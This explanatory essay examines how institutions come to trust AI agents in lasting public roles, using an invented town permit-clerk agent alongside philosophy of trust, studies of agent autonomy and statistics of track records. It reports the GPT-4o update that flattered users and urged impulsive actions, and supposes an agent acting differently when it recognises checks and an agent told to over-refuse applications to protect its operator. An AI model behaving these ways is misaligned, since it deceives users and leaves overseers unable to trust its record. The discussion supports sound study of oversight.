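# How institutions and communities come to trust AI agents with lasting public roles

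## What it means to trust an AI agent in a public role

An AI agent is an AI model together with the instructions, memory and tools that let it carry out tasks over time with limited supervision. Some agents now have continuing public roles. They answer citizens' questions, edit shared works, review volunteers' contributions to a project, or hold an official title. People often speak of trusting such agents, but philosophers disagree about whether trusting them is possible at all. The answer matters because it affects whom a person may blame when an agent gets something wrong.

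Every AI agent in a public role has a developer, an operator and a host. The developer trains the AI model, the operator sets up, instructs and runs the agent, and the host is the institution or community in which the agent works. One organisation can be more than one of these (a city's own IT department might run an agent for the city), but a developer may never have heard of the host.

A sustained public role is a continuing set of duties that an agent holds under a stable name and that affects people who did not choose the agent. The last condition separates it from the work of a private assistant, which drafts emails or plans trips for the person who chose it and can quickly be replaced if it disappoints them. A single-use tool, such as a program that translates one letter, carries nothing over from one use to the next, so it has no continuing duties and no history for anyone to judge.

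An invented example is a small town's AI permit clerk, which answers residents' questions about the building rules, decides simple applications and schedules inspections. It does this for years under one name on the town's website. A software company, the operator, runs it under contract. A different company, the developer, trained the model. The town is the host. A resident who wants to build a porch has no other clerk to go to.

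She will have to obey the clerk's refusal whether or not she trusts the clerk. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) observe in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review of research on how people and machines interact, that delegation and organisational rules can give a machine's outputs authority even where the machine has no human understanding of its role. The town grants the clerk this formal authority, but any trust has to come from the people who deal with the clerk.

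### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Either can exist without the other, as when people trust a swindler or fail to trust someone honest. Trust is calibrated when it matches the trusted party's trustworthiness for the task in question.

Research on AI has blurred this distinction. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two conferences on AI ethics and note that writers in the wider field use "trustworthiness" for both an objective attribute of a system and a person's perception of it. For the invented clerk, an audit of its decisions would measure the attribute and a survey of residents would measure the perception. A town that ran only the survey could find that its clerk was popular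 without learning how many permits it had wrongly refused.

Both notions are also relative to a task. Philosophers usually treat trust as a three-place relation, in which one party trusts another to do a particular thing. A resident might sensibly trust the clerk to book an inspection but still want a human planner to interpret an ambiguous clause about historic façades.

Trust is harder to distinguish from reliance, and most later writers start from the distinction that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* in 1986. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Baier remarks that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them, because they had counted only on his habits. For Baier, someone who trusts also counts on the other person's good will. She therefore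 describes trust, as a first approximation, as accepting that another person could show one ill will or indifference but not expecting them to. By her test, a person we trust can betray us, or at least let us down, if they fail us, while a person or thing we merely rely on can only disappoint us.

People can rely on something without trusting it. Baier notes that after somebody has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, now with suspicion. Residents of the invented town are in a similar position from the first day, because they must file with the clerk regardless of what they think of it. How often they use it is therefore poor evidence that they trust it.

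Baier also ties trust to discretion. To entrust something to a person is to give that person some latitude in looking after it, within limits that normal people can pick up from context. In her example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He has acted in an untrustworthy way, however good his intentions. An AI permit clerk that redrew the plans in a porch application to improve them would overstep in the same way, even if the new design were better.

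These points lead to two working definitions. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform, without holding it to an obligation. Trust is willingness to be vulnerable to another's conduct, usually with the expectation that the other will honour an obligation. Some accounts of trust do not require the obligation.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Researchers who study organisations have mostly used a psychological model that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In their model, this willingness depends on how the truster judges the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

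Ability means skill in the relevant domain. The permit clerk has this ability if it works from the current building code, reads site plans correctly and sends the inspector to the right address on the right day.

In the original model, benevolence is the other party's wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Nobody can observe such a wish in the AI permit clerk, but a resident can observe whether it points out an exemption she did not ask about or lets her pay for a full permit she does not need. Benevolence would lead a human clerk to point out the exemption.

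Integrity means adhering to principles that the truster finds acceptable. For the clerk, it would mean applying the same boundary rule to a newcomer and to a councillor's brother, giving the real reasons for a refusal, and being straightforward about what it is.

Similar lists recur in work on AI. Mehrotra and colleagues cite one that includes competence, reliability, transparency, benevolence and ethical integrity, and they find that the research they reviewed often prioritizes technical precision over social and ethical considerations. As a result, ability has the most developed measures, and a town choosing an AI clerk will find many more figures on accuracy than on even-handedness.

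The model of Mayer and his colleagues explains why people come to trust. They built it for employees and managers, who can clearly be benevolent, and it does not settle whether an agent's helpful conduct is benevolence or only resembles it. Answering that question requires going back to the philosophers.

### Interests and commitments

Many writers have criticized Baier's appeal to good will. Onora O'Neill's counterexample, which later writers repeat, is a patient who trusts a doctor because the doctor is professional, without considering good will. People seem to trust public officials in much the same way. The two alternatives most relevant here base trust on interest and on commitment.

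Russell Hardin, a political scientist, called his account of trust "encapsulated interest", and InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces his statement of it. On this view, I trust you because I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously. You value continuing our relationship, so my interests become part of your own. This account fits the permit clerk awkwardly because the agent has no stake in any relationship. The software company does, but its relationship is with the town, which renews the contract. The company therefore has reason to consider a resident's interests only so far as her complaints reach the town hall.

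The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection, using the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them nearby for his sexual daydreams. He values the relationship and serves most of their interests, so he is trustworthy on Hardin's account. The women would disagree if they knew his motive. The objection seems right, and it suggests that Hardin described a kind of reliability rather than trustworthiness.

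Katherine Hawley defines trust in terms of commitment, not motives. To trust someone to do something, as Metapsychology's review of Hawley's *How To Be Trustworthy* quotes her, is to believe that she has a commitment to doing it and to rely on her to meet it. To distrust her is to believe that she has the commitment but decline to rely on her to meet it. A person can therefore be unreliable without being untrustworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* takes up Hawley's example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch, so that you come to rely on the leftovers. If one day she brings the right amount, she has not betrayed you, because she never committed herself to feeding you.

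Hawley's account suits public office better than the others. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019), which draws on her work, holds that when citizens trust or distrust officials, they are mainly judging what commitments the officials have and whether they are fulfilling them, rather than whether they want to serve the public. If the town's website carries a promise to decide simple permits within ten working days, a resident can trust that promise without knowing how anyone feels, but the question of whose promise it is remains.

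### The argument that people can only rely on AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, answers that it can never be the machine's. His target was the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines asked for trustworthiness in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. In outline the argument runs:

1. To trust a party is to expect it to act from good will or from a commitment, so that its failure could amount to betrayal.
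2. AI systems have neither good will nor commitments.
3. So nobody can trust an AI system. People can only rely on one.

Ryan reaches this conclusion by sorting theories of trust into rational, affective and normative accounts. All three require the truster to have confidence in the other party, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its actions. AI can meet those conditions, and on the rational account they are enough, since trust is simply a favourable prediction. Ryan replies that this is reliance, not trust, and uses Nancy Potter's example of an employer who treats his female staff decently only because he fears legal sanctions. Although they can predict his conduct very well, they do not trust him, so he could disappoint them but not betray them.

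The affective account adds that the trusted party must care about the truster and respond to the fact that she is counting on it. Ryan argues that an AI system can imitate such a response but feels nothing, so nothing matters to it. The normative account requires the trusted party to understand what others expect of it and to be an appropriate target of blame. Ryan denies that AI meets these requirements either.

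He supports the denial with a story from Herman Tavani about a future car with a robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, and he orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its task is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down but concedes that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, since its programming left it no alternative.

Ryan also has a practical worry that if a company can describe its product as trustworthy in its own right, it can blame the product for any harm the product causes. He thinks it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash by saying the car had made the decision.

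Ryan partly acknowledges the limits of his argument. He confined it to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. A permit clerk that runs on a general-purpose language model does not fit that description well, nor does it fit his picture of an AI system that produces pre-defined emotional responses. But his main reasons do not depend on how many tasks a system can perform. A very capable agent would still fail his tests if it felt nothing and nobody could sensibly blame it. Ryan's paper assumes that AI systems feel nothing and does not set out to prove it.

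### Whether trust needs motives or commitments

Institutions are a difficult case for the opening premise, because people say they trust courts, hospitals and airlines, none of which have feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers accept such talk only where this trust shares important features with trust between persons. Hawley herself doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance carries over to groups. Ryan is more permissive. He discusses a passenger who resents an airline for poor service without resenting any particular crew member, and he allows that trust in an organisation may rest on its normative commitments to its customers.

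That concession weakens his case, because if an airline with no inner life can be a proper object of trust, then trust does not require emotional states or good will, and the affective part of his argument no longer counts against AI as such. His demand for an answerable party still stands. An airline can apologise, refund the fare, change its policy and appear in court. The invented permit clerk can produce the text of an apology, but the town would have to pay for the delay.

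The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen also challenges the premise in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, which argues that people can have a form of trust in ropes, ladders and the ground. To trust something in this sense is to not question that it will do its job. This attitude combines a disposition to accept at once that the thing will perform with a second disposition to turn aside questions about that acceptance. It comes in degrees, and strong enough evidence can break it.

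Nguyen's account separates trust from reliance without mentioning motives. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but does not trust it, so she tests each foothold. On a pavement, she trusts the ground and thinks about something else. Nguyen collects testimony from earthquake survivors who described the ground as having betrayed them, although they still had to stand on it. He also describes how another driver swerved across the road and hit him head-on. Afterward, his opinion of the average driver's good will did not change, and he relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer stop thinking about them.

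He explains the sense of betrayal by saying that we take trusted things into our own activity, so their failure feels like a failure of our own memory or hands. He does not think that the rope deserves moral criticism. He regards the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others and does not want it to replace accounts of trust in persons. He is more confident that this form of trust exists than he is about the details of his analysis. Some philosophers call talk of trusting things metaphorical, and he replies that one would still have to explain why people use this metaphor.

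A contractor who has had three years of correct answers from the permit office's agent shows this attitude by booking a concrete delivery based on its latest message, without calling the town hall. If Nguyen is right, the contractor trusts the agent, and Ryan's premise is false as a claim about all trust. Ryan could make the narrower claim that the kind of trust whose breach gives someone a moral complaint requires a party with commitments. That claim is plausible, and it is probably the one that matters for public office.

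### Whether an agent can have obligations

The other premise, that AI agents have no commitments, looks less secure in public roles, where commitments don't quite depend on making a promise in a certain frame of mind. A human clerk acquires duties from her post on her first morning, whether or not she is enthusiastic about them. She must apply the current code, give reasons and treat like cases alike. Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that when an operative norm requires someone to do something, we are entitled by default to trust them to do it, without further positive reasons, unless something counts against it. A stranger walking into a permit office seems to reason this way.

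It is less clear whether the norm still binds the holder of the post when the holder is a machine, or binds only the town. Mona Simion has argued elsewhere, with Christoph Kelp, that AI systems can have obligations that derive from their functions, and that a system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets them. On this view, a system can have obligations without having feelings. An AI clerk that refuses permits for lawful porches fails at its function, just as a heart does when it doesn't pump.

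One could go further and say that an AI agent has a functional commitment, meaning a stable disposition, produced by training and instructions, to treat certain rules as binding in new cases. Having a function is not enough for commitment, since even a bookshelf has one. But an agent differs from a bookshelf in ways that seem relevant: it can state the rule, apply it to a porch whose shape nobody foresaw, compare its own past decision with the rule and issue a correction. Yasseri and colleagues warn, however, against inferring intentions or moral commitments from people's social responses to machines, and the same caution applies to an agent's fluent statements about its duties.

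On balance, the premise holds only for functional commitments. Agents can have these, and they support the judgement that an agent did what it ought not to have done. They do not make the agent a party that undertook the duty, understood the stakes and can answer for a breach. A resident who says of an AI clerk "the clerk should have approved this" is speaking literally, but if she says "the clerk wronged me", the party that wronged her is probably someone else.

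### Trust in the people behind the agent

The obvious candidates for who is being trusted are the developer, the operator and the host. Ryan says that eBay users rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company, or the individuals in it, to keep the auctions honest. Sanford Goldberg similarly says that when a phone fails, the sense of betrayal is really aimed at the corporation that made it.

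Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, develop the idea using Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which persons exist through their relationships. They criticise regulators and engineers for treating trust as a property they can design into a system and certify. On their account, a user of an AI system has indirect relationships with its developers, its deployers and even lawmakers, and trust in AI is trust in those relationships. It follows that a designer who encourages people to depend too heavily on a system has broken norms of honesty and respect towards them, and that distrust can be a reasonable response to a history of surveillance or exclusion, even if the system is certified.

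Andreas Matthias offers a serious rival to this view, arguing that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. If Matthias is right, a resident who wants to hold someone accountable for the agent's actions may find no one. Ryan answers that companies have always had a duty to ensure that their products do no harm, and that this duty still applies when the product is autonomous. His answer is convincing for a permit office, because the town chose to delegate to the agent and can stop doing so.

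Nguyen's objection is harder to answer. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope learns little from the manufacturer's good intentions, because the rope's safety depends on what it has been through. He adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often do not understand how those systems work. After three years of software updates and accumulated notes on past cases, the invented clerk is much like the old rope. Decent people at the town hall and a conscientious software company give a resident reason to expect redress if something goes wrong, but less reason to believe the clerk's answer today about the porch.

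### A wrongly refused permit

Suppose, in the same invented case, that the town council changed the rule to let porches stand closer to the boundary, but the planning office forgot to send the new text to the software company. A resident applies for a porch that the new rule permits. The clerk refuses it under the old rule, and the resident loses her builder for the season. Has anyone betrayed her?

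Baier would look for a failure of good will. The agent had no good will to withhold, so it could disappoint the resident but not betray her. The planning office meant no harm, and its forgetfulness may or may not express indifference, so "let down" fits better than "betrayed". On Hardin's account, the resident has learned that the town made her interests part of its own less than she supposed, so her trust was a bad bet. In the model of Mayer and his colleagues, the episode is evidence about ability, and it will make her less willing to depend on the clerk. The model doesn't treat betrayal separately.

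Hawley's account gives the firmest answer. The town breached the resident's trust, even though nobody bore her ill will, because it was committed to applying its own rules, she relied on it to do so, and it did not. Ryan's reasoning also puts the fault on the town, and partly on the software company if it had no procedure for checking that its text was current. Amugongo and his colleagues would look at the whole set of relationships, including whether residents had any say in how the clerk should work.

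For Nguyen, the outcome depends on how the resident treated the clerk's answers. If she had stopped questioning them, she may well feel betrayed by the clerk, as one might by a faulty memory, though she has no moral complaint against it. If she had double-checked every message for years, she only relied on it. On the functional view, it is not clear that the agent failed, since it correctly applied the text it had.

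Some of these verdicts change if the error has a different cause. If the town supplied the right text and the agent misread it, the agent falls short of its function. The town has still failed to decide by its own rules, but if it and the company had tested the agent with reasonable care, the failure looks excusable, and the resident may be justified in feeling only disappointment towards them. Suppose instead that the company had instructed the agent to refuse doubtful applications so that the company would never appear in a report about unsafe porches. This is a betrayal even under Baier's demanding test, because someone treated the resident's interests as expendable.

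In all of these versions, the town owes the resident a correct decision, but the agent itself does not betray her in a way that would justify a moral complaint against it.

### The host, the peers and the people served

Talk of whether "people trust the clerk" conceals at least three different trusters, with different powers and different things to lose.

The host trusts the agent when it hands over the work. A town manager can read an AI clerk's logs, test it on old applications and suspend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, beyond some threshold, the more you monitor and constrain another party, the less you are trusting it. A well-run host may therefore need little trust in its agent, because it can rely on the agent under supervision.

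Peers are those who work alongside the agent. For example, the inspector who drives to the addresses on the clerk's schedule sees a small part of its work every day. Yasseri and colleagues raise the possibility that people expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. Some peers are also AI agents. If a county's agent takes property records from the permit clerk, neither can feel let down, and "trust" between them can only mean a policy of accepting the other's outputs without checking. Such arrangements can go wrong without any human noticing at first. Yasseri and colleagues also cite Wikipedia's automated editing programs, some of which had long-running conflicts with one another.

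The people the agent serves are in the weakest position. The resident did not choose the clerk, cannot read its logs and usually sees only the decision in her own case. The theories above fit her situation best, because vulnerability that one cannot reduce by monitoring is close to the centre of what philosophers mean by trust. A host's dashboard also helps her least. Suppose the manager knows that the clerk decides 98 applications in 100 correctly. The resident whose porch was refused still cannot tell whether her application is one of the two it got wrong.

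## What a record of good service shows

A resident who cannot read the AI permit clerk's logs can still ask how its past decisions turned out, and a town manager will ask the same thing before letting the clerk handle larger projects. After an agent has held a post for some years, its record is often the best evidence anyone has about it. But people tend to conclude more from the record than it supports, and an update to the agent can suddenly make much of the record irrelevant.

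### Matching trust to capability

The usual account of calibrated trust comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, compares a person's trust in an automated system with what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. But capability is only part of a public agent's trustworthiness, since a clerk might be able to apply the rules evenly and still not do it.

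Trust can also follow capability too coarsely. If a resident trusts a clerk that errs once in ten cases about as much as one that errs once in a thousand, her trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution. They use "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A builder whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the invented clerk's inspection bookings more than its reading of the clause on historic façades. If his trust also has high temporal specificity, it drops in the weeks after the council amends the code, when the clerk's text may be out of date, and recovers once the planning office confirms the new text.

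A record of good service is evidence of what Lee and See call performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. They distinguish performance from process (how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). These three correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence in the model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. People infer one from another, for instance concluding from years of correct refusals that the clerk's method is sound. But research on trust between people, which Lee and See summarise, suggests that trust with a single basis can be volatile, and that understanding someone's motives makes trust less fragile than reliable performance alone does. If the same holds for agents, a town that trusts its clerk only because of a clean record should expect that trust to drop sharply at the first serious error.

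### How people react when a machine errs

The best-known experiments on such a drop are about statistical models. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In the basic design, participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real past students had done. Before the main task, some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the actual result for each. Others made 15 predictions of their own, did both, or did neither. Everyone then predicted the results of ten more students, after choosing whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own. In two of the studies, participants instead ranked American states by number of airline passengers.

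The model was more accurate in every study, with human forecasts having 15–29% more error in the admissions task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Among those who saw both forecasters at work, 83% saw the model do better. Even this group tended to choose the model less often than people with no experience of it, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen neither forecaster and about 2.5 among those who had watched only the model. Watching a human make larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies.

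Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that these experiments concern what people do after seeing an algorithm err, though writers often cite them as evidence that people avoid algorithms in general. They also argue that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. The three researchers who ran the original experiments qualified their result in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, where they found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

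Later reviews suggest that people show both reactions, depending on the setting. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27, where d measures a difference in standard deviations). Otherwise they preferred humans, and by a larger margin (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales. They might also prefer it for a standard fence permit, but a family asking for a wheelchair ramp that crosses the building line would probably want a person.

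Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a smaller average aversion among consumers (d = −0.21) in 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments. They argue that this aversion is often an artefact of how researchers study it. According to their online repository, the effects are smaller in more realistic studies. Li, Lai and Wang (2025) add in a third meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, that acceptance depends on an AI's role and scope of expertise as well as its capability. None of these averages shows how one person's trust in one agent changes over months of dealing with it.

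### Autonomy that grows with use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published some field data on that question in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study examined how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but the user can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by about 750 sessions.

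Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from start to stop. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they supervise as they gain experience, from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, reporting on the study, stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the rate nearly doubled but experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

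The longest stretches of work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Among Anthropic's staff, from August to December, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Calibrated trust would produce roughly this pattern, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

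The data record what people allowed, so their beliefs have to be inferred. Some users may have turned off approvals because the prompts annoyed them. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to stay, so part of the rise could come from disappointed users leaving. Anthropic acknowledges that its default settings have an effect and that the data are limited because they come from one company and mostly one kind of work. It also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

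Software is an unusually favourable case because a user can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to take another form, where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. Much permit work is like this. A Claude Code user also chose the agent and can stop it mid-task. In the invented town, only the manager has that power, so the study gives some evidence about how hosts might come to trust agents but very little about how residents might.

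There is less independent evidence on agents. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar in which experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent, and a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues in which the agents organisations had deployed tended to be simple and supervised by humans. People who trust automation more may not watch it less. In an older experiment that Lee and See report, where the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for the others.

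Outside software, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. The team, led by Google's Jigsaw unit, found that even consequential errors did not much change how people used a chatbot if they felt it had made them more capable. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the slides herself and kept using the chatbot. A medical student who was misled by a chatbot about an investment said this could not break his trust because he had never had any.

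This finding is compatible with algorithm aversion, although it looks like the opposite. Beacock and colleagues recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so anyone who had given up after a bad error was unlikely to be in the sample. In Baier's terms, the student had only relied on the chatbot, so his continued use does not show that trust survived the error.

### A thousand permits without a serious error

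A clerk with a clean record can still have an error rate above zero. Suppose the invented clerk has decided 1,000 applications, and the town has checked all of them and found no serious error, such as an unlawful refusal or the approval of an unsafe structure. If the clerk's rate of serious error is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of 1,000 clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000. A clerk with an error rate of 0.1% would therefore have about a 37% chance of producing this record, while one with a rate of 0.3% would have only about a 5% chance.

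The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance falls to exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/1,000 = 0.3%.

The same shortcut works for other long records. After *n* independent cases without an error, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

A small town might never receive 100,000 applications, but a company that runs the same clerk for a hundred towns could handle that many in a year or two. At the upper bound of 0.3%, those cases would include 300 serious errors, though the likely number is lower.

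To estimate the likely number, the town needs a starting assumption. Suppose it first treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *s* errors in *n* cases, the expected error rate is then (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the clean record this is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. On the same assumption, the chance that the next 1,000 cases will also be clean is 1,001/2,001, almost exactly one half. The choice of prior matters when there are no errors to count. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, halves the expected error rate.

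Now suppose the clerk wrongly refuses applicant number 1,001. With the uniform prior, the expected error rate roughly doubles, to 2/1,003, or about 0.2%. The 95% upper bound rises by less, from 0.3% to about 0.47%. A calibrated observer should notice the change, but the expected rate is still low. If the previous human clerks made serious errors in 1% of cases, the agent's expected rate is about a fifth of theirs, and dropping the agent would repeat the mistake of the participants who bet against the better forecaster.

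In practice trust may fall much further. According to earlier research cited in *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026), trust is far easier to destroy than to rebuild, and people react especially strongly when automation they expected to be nearly perfect fails.

A strong reaction to an error can be reasonable. The statistical model in the admissions experiments made errors because students' success is hard to predict, and one error told participants little about the next. By contrast, an AI permit clerk that misreads a clause will probably misread it every time the clause applies. An apology may matter to the resident, but the town should still find out the cause before it updates any estimate, because the doubling from 1/1,002 to 2/1,003 assumes that errors are unrelated.

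### What the 0.3% assumes

Real applications are rarely independent. Suppose the 1,000 cases fall into 50 kinds, with 20 nearly identical applications of each, and the clerk always treats applications of one kind alike. The town has then seen only 50 independent tests, and the upper bound on the share of kinds that the clerk gets wrong is about 6%. For less extreme clustering, a standard approximation is to divide the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation of outcomes within it. With clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 95 independent ones, and the bound is about 3%.

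Future applicants may also differ from past ones because they have learned from them. If a builder discovers that the clerk accepts any drawing labelled "temporary structure", drawings with that label will become common, but a record from before the discovery will contain few of them.

The bound also doesn't measure how bad an error would be, so it is a poor guide when the stakes change. If the clerk did well on applications for porches and fences, the town might be tempted to give it ones involving load-bearing walls. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 past applications involved structural work. Ten clean cases give an upper bound of about 26% on the error rate for that work. Many agents' records probably include few high-stakes cases. Anthropic sampled agent actions from its customers' systems and classified most as low-risk and only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. An agent can build up a long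 clean record on low-risk work without anyone learning how it handles irreversible decisions.

The calculation also assumes that the town would have seen any serious error. A wrongly refused applicant may drop the porch project without complaining. If the town had relied on complaints and only half of serious errors led to one, the bound would be 0.6%. And if a human planner corrected the clerk's drafts before they went out, the clean record reflects their combined work and does not show how the clerk would perform without the planner. Anthropic found that 73% of the agent actions it sampled appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, though it thinks its method overstates this, so records that combine agent and human work are probably common.

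An agent might also behave differently when nobody is checking, even without any intent to deceive. For instance, test applications might all carry the same placeholder address, and training might have made the model more careful with anything that resembles a test. The town's best protection is to pick decided cases at random and check them afterwards, so that nothing in an application shows whether it will be checked. If all 1,000 checked cases were recognisable as checks, they would support no firm conclusion about the rest.

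### Why copies fail together

The clerks in the hundred towns in the example are all copies of one agent, running on the same model with nearly the same instructions. Given the same unusual clause, the copies are likely to misread it in the same way.

Suppose a state amends its building code, and each town's clerk has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the amendment. If a hundred towns have human clerks who read it independently, one town on average will get it wrong, and a neighbouring town may notice. If the clerks are identical copies of one AI, there is a 99% chance that no town gets it wrong and a 1% chance that every town does. The expected number of affected towns is one in both cases, but if the copies are wrong, the failure is statewide and no town will see a neighbour deciding differently.

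For the same reason, a second copy is a weak check on the first. If the clerk makes serious errors in 0.3% of cases and an independent reviewer catches nine in ten of them, serious errors remain in 0.03% of cases. If the reviewer is a copy with the same blind spots, the rate may stay close to 0.3%. Yasseri and colleagues list correlated errors among the dangers of making human and machine capabilities depend on each other. Human officials share blind spots too, especially if they trained together, but rarely all of them.

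Uniformity does make it faster to build a record. If the copies really are the same, a case handled without error in one town is evidence about the clerk in every other town, and together the towns could learn in a month what would take one town years. The pooled record still needs variety, because a hundred towns that each approve the same standard fence have tested only one kind of decision.

### A change of conduct under one name

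The calculation also assumes that the agent has not changed, but developers change their models often and usually keep the name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since introducing it in May 2024. The model became noticeably more sycophantic after OpenAI rolled out an update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions.

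On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash* (2025).

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the harm, though each had looked beneficial alone. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers highly, and the new signal weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

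The review before release is more instructive for anyone judging an agent's record. The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release, a decision it later called wrong. It also did not announce the update prominently, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

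OpenAI wrote this account itself, but it admits enough of its own mistakes there to be believable on the main facts. A user with eleven months' experience of GPT-4o could not have used that experience to predict how the model would behave that weekend. The model's name had not changed, so users could not tell from it that their experience had become a poor guide.

A similar update to the invented clerk might be harder to notice. A more agreeable clerk would approve porches too close to the boundary and compliment applicants on their designs, and applicants would rate it more highly. The neighbours who lost their light would not be asked for ratings, so the town would not learn of the problem until they took legal action.

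### How much of the old record carries over

When an agent is updated but keeps the same name, the town's promises to residents still hold. But evidence from the old version's service does not carry over to the new version merely because it holds the same post. People sometimes trust a newcomer because of their role. Lee and See note, for example, that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. An updated agent can gain trust this way only if its host has comparable procedures for deciding what may fill the role.

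One way to handle a change is to count only a fraction *w* of the old cases. After 1,000 clean cases, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is then about 3/(1,000*w*). That is about 0.3% if the whole record counts, 0.6% if half does, and 3% if only a tenth does. Over 100,000 future cases, the upper bound is about 300 serious errors if the whole record counts and 3,000 if a tenth does. No formula gives *w*, so the town has to judge it from what changed.

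An agent's earlier record should count for little once a new model replaces the old one, even if the new model scores better on general tests, because it may make fewer mistakes overall but make them where the old one was sound. Even a change of instructions that looks minor can alter a model's conduct without retraining, which is why OpenAI used an instruction change as its emergency remedy for GPT-4o. In some agents, editing a file that describes the agent's personality can have the same effect. If a boundary rule is corrected, a sensible town would keep most of the record for applications the rule doesn't affect and almost none for those it does.

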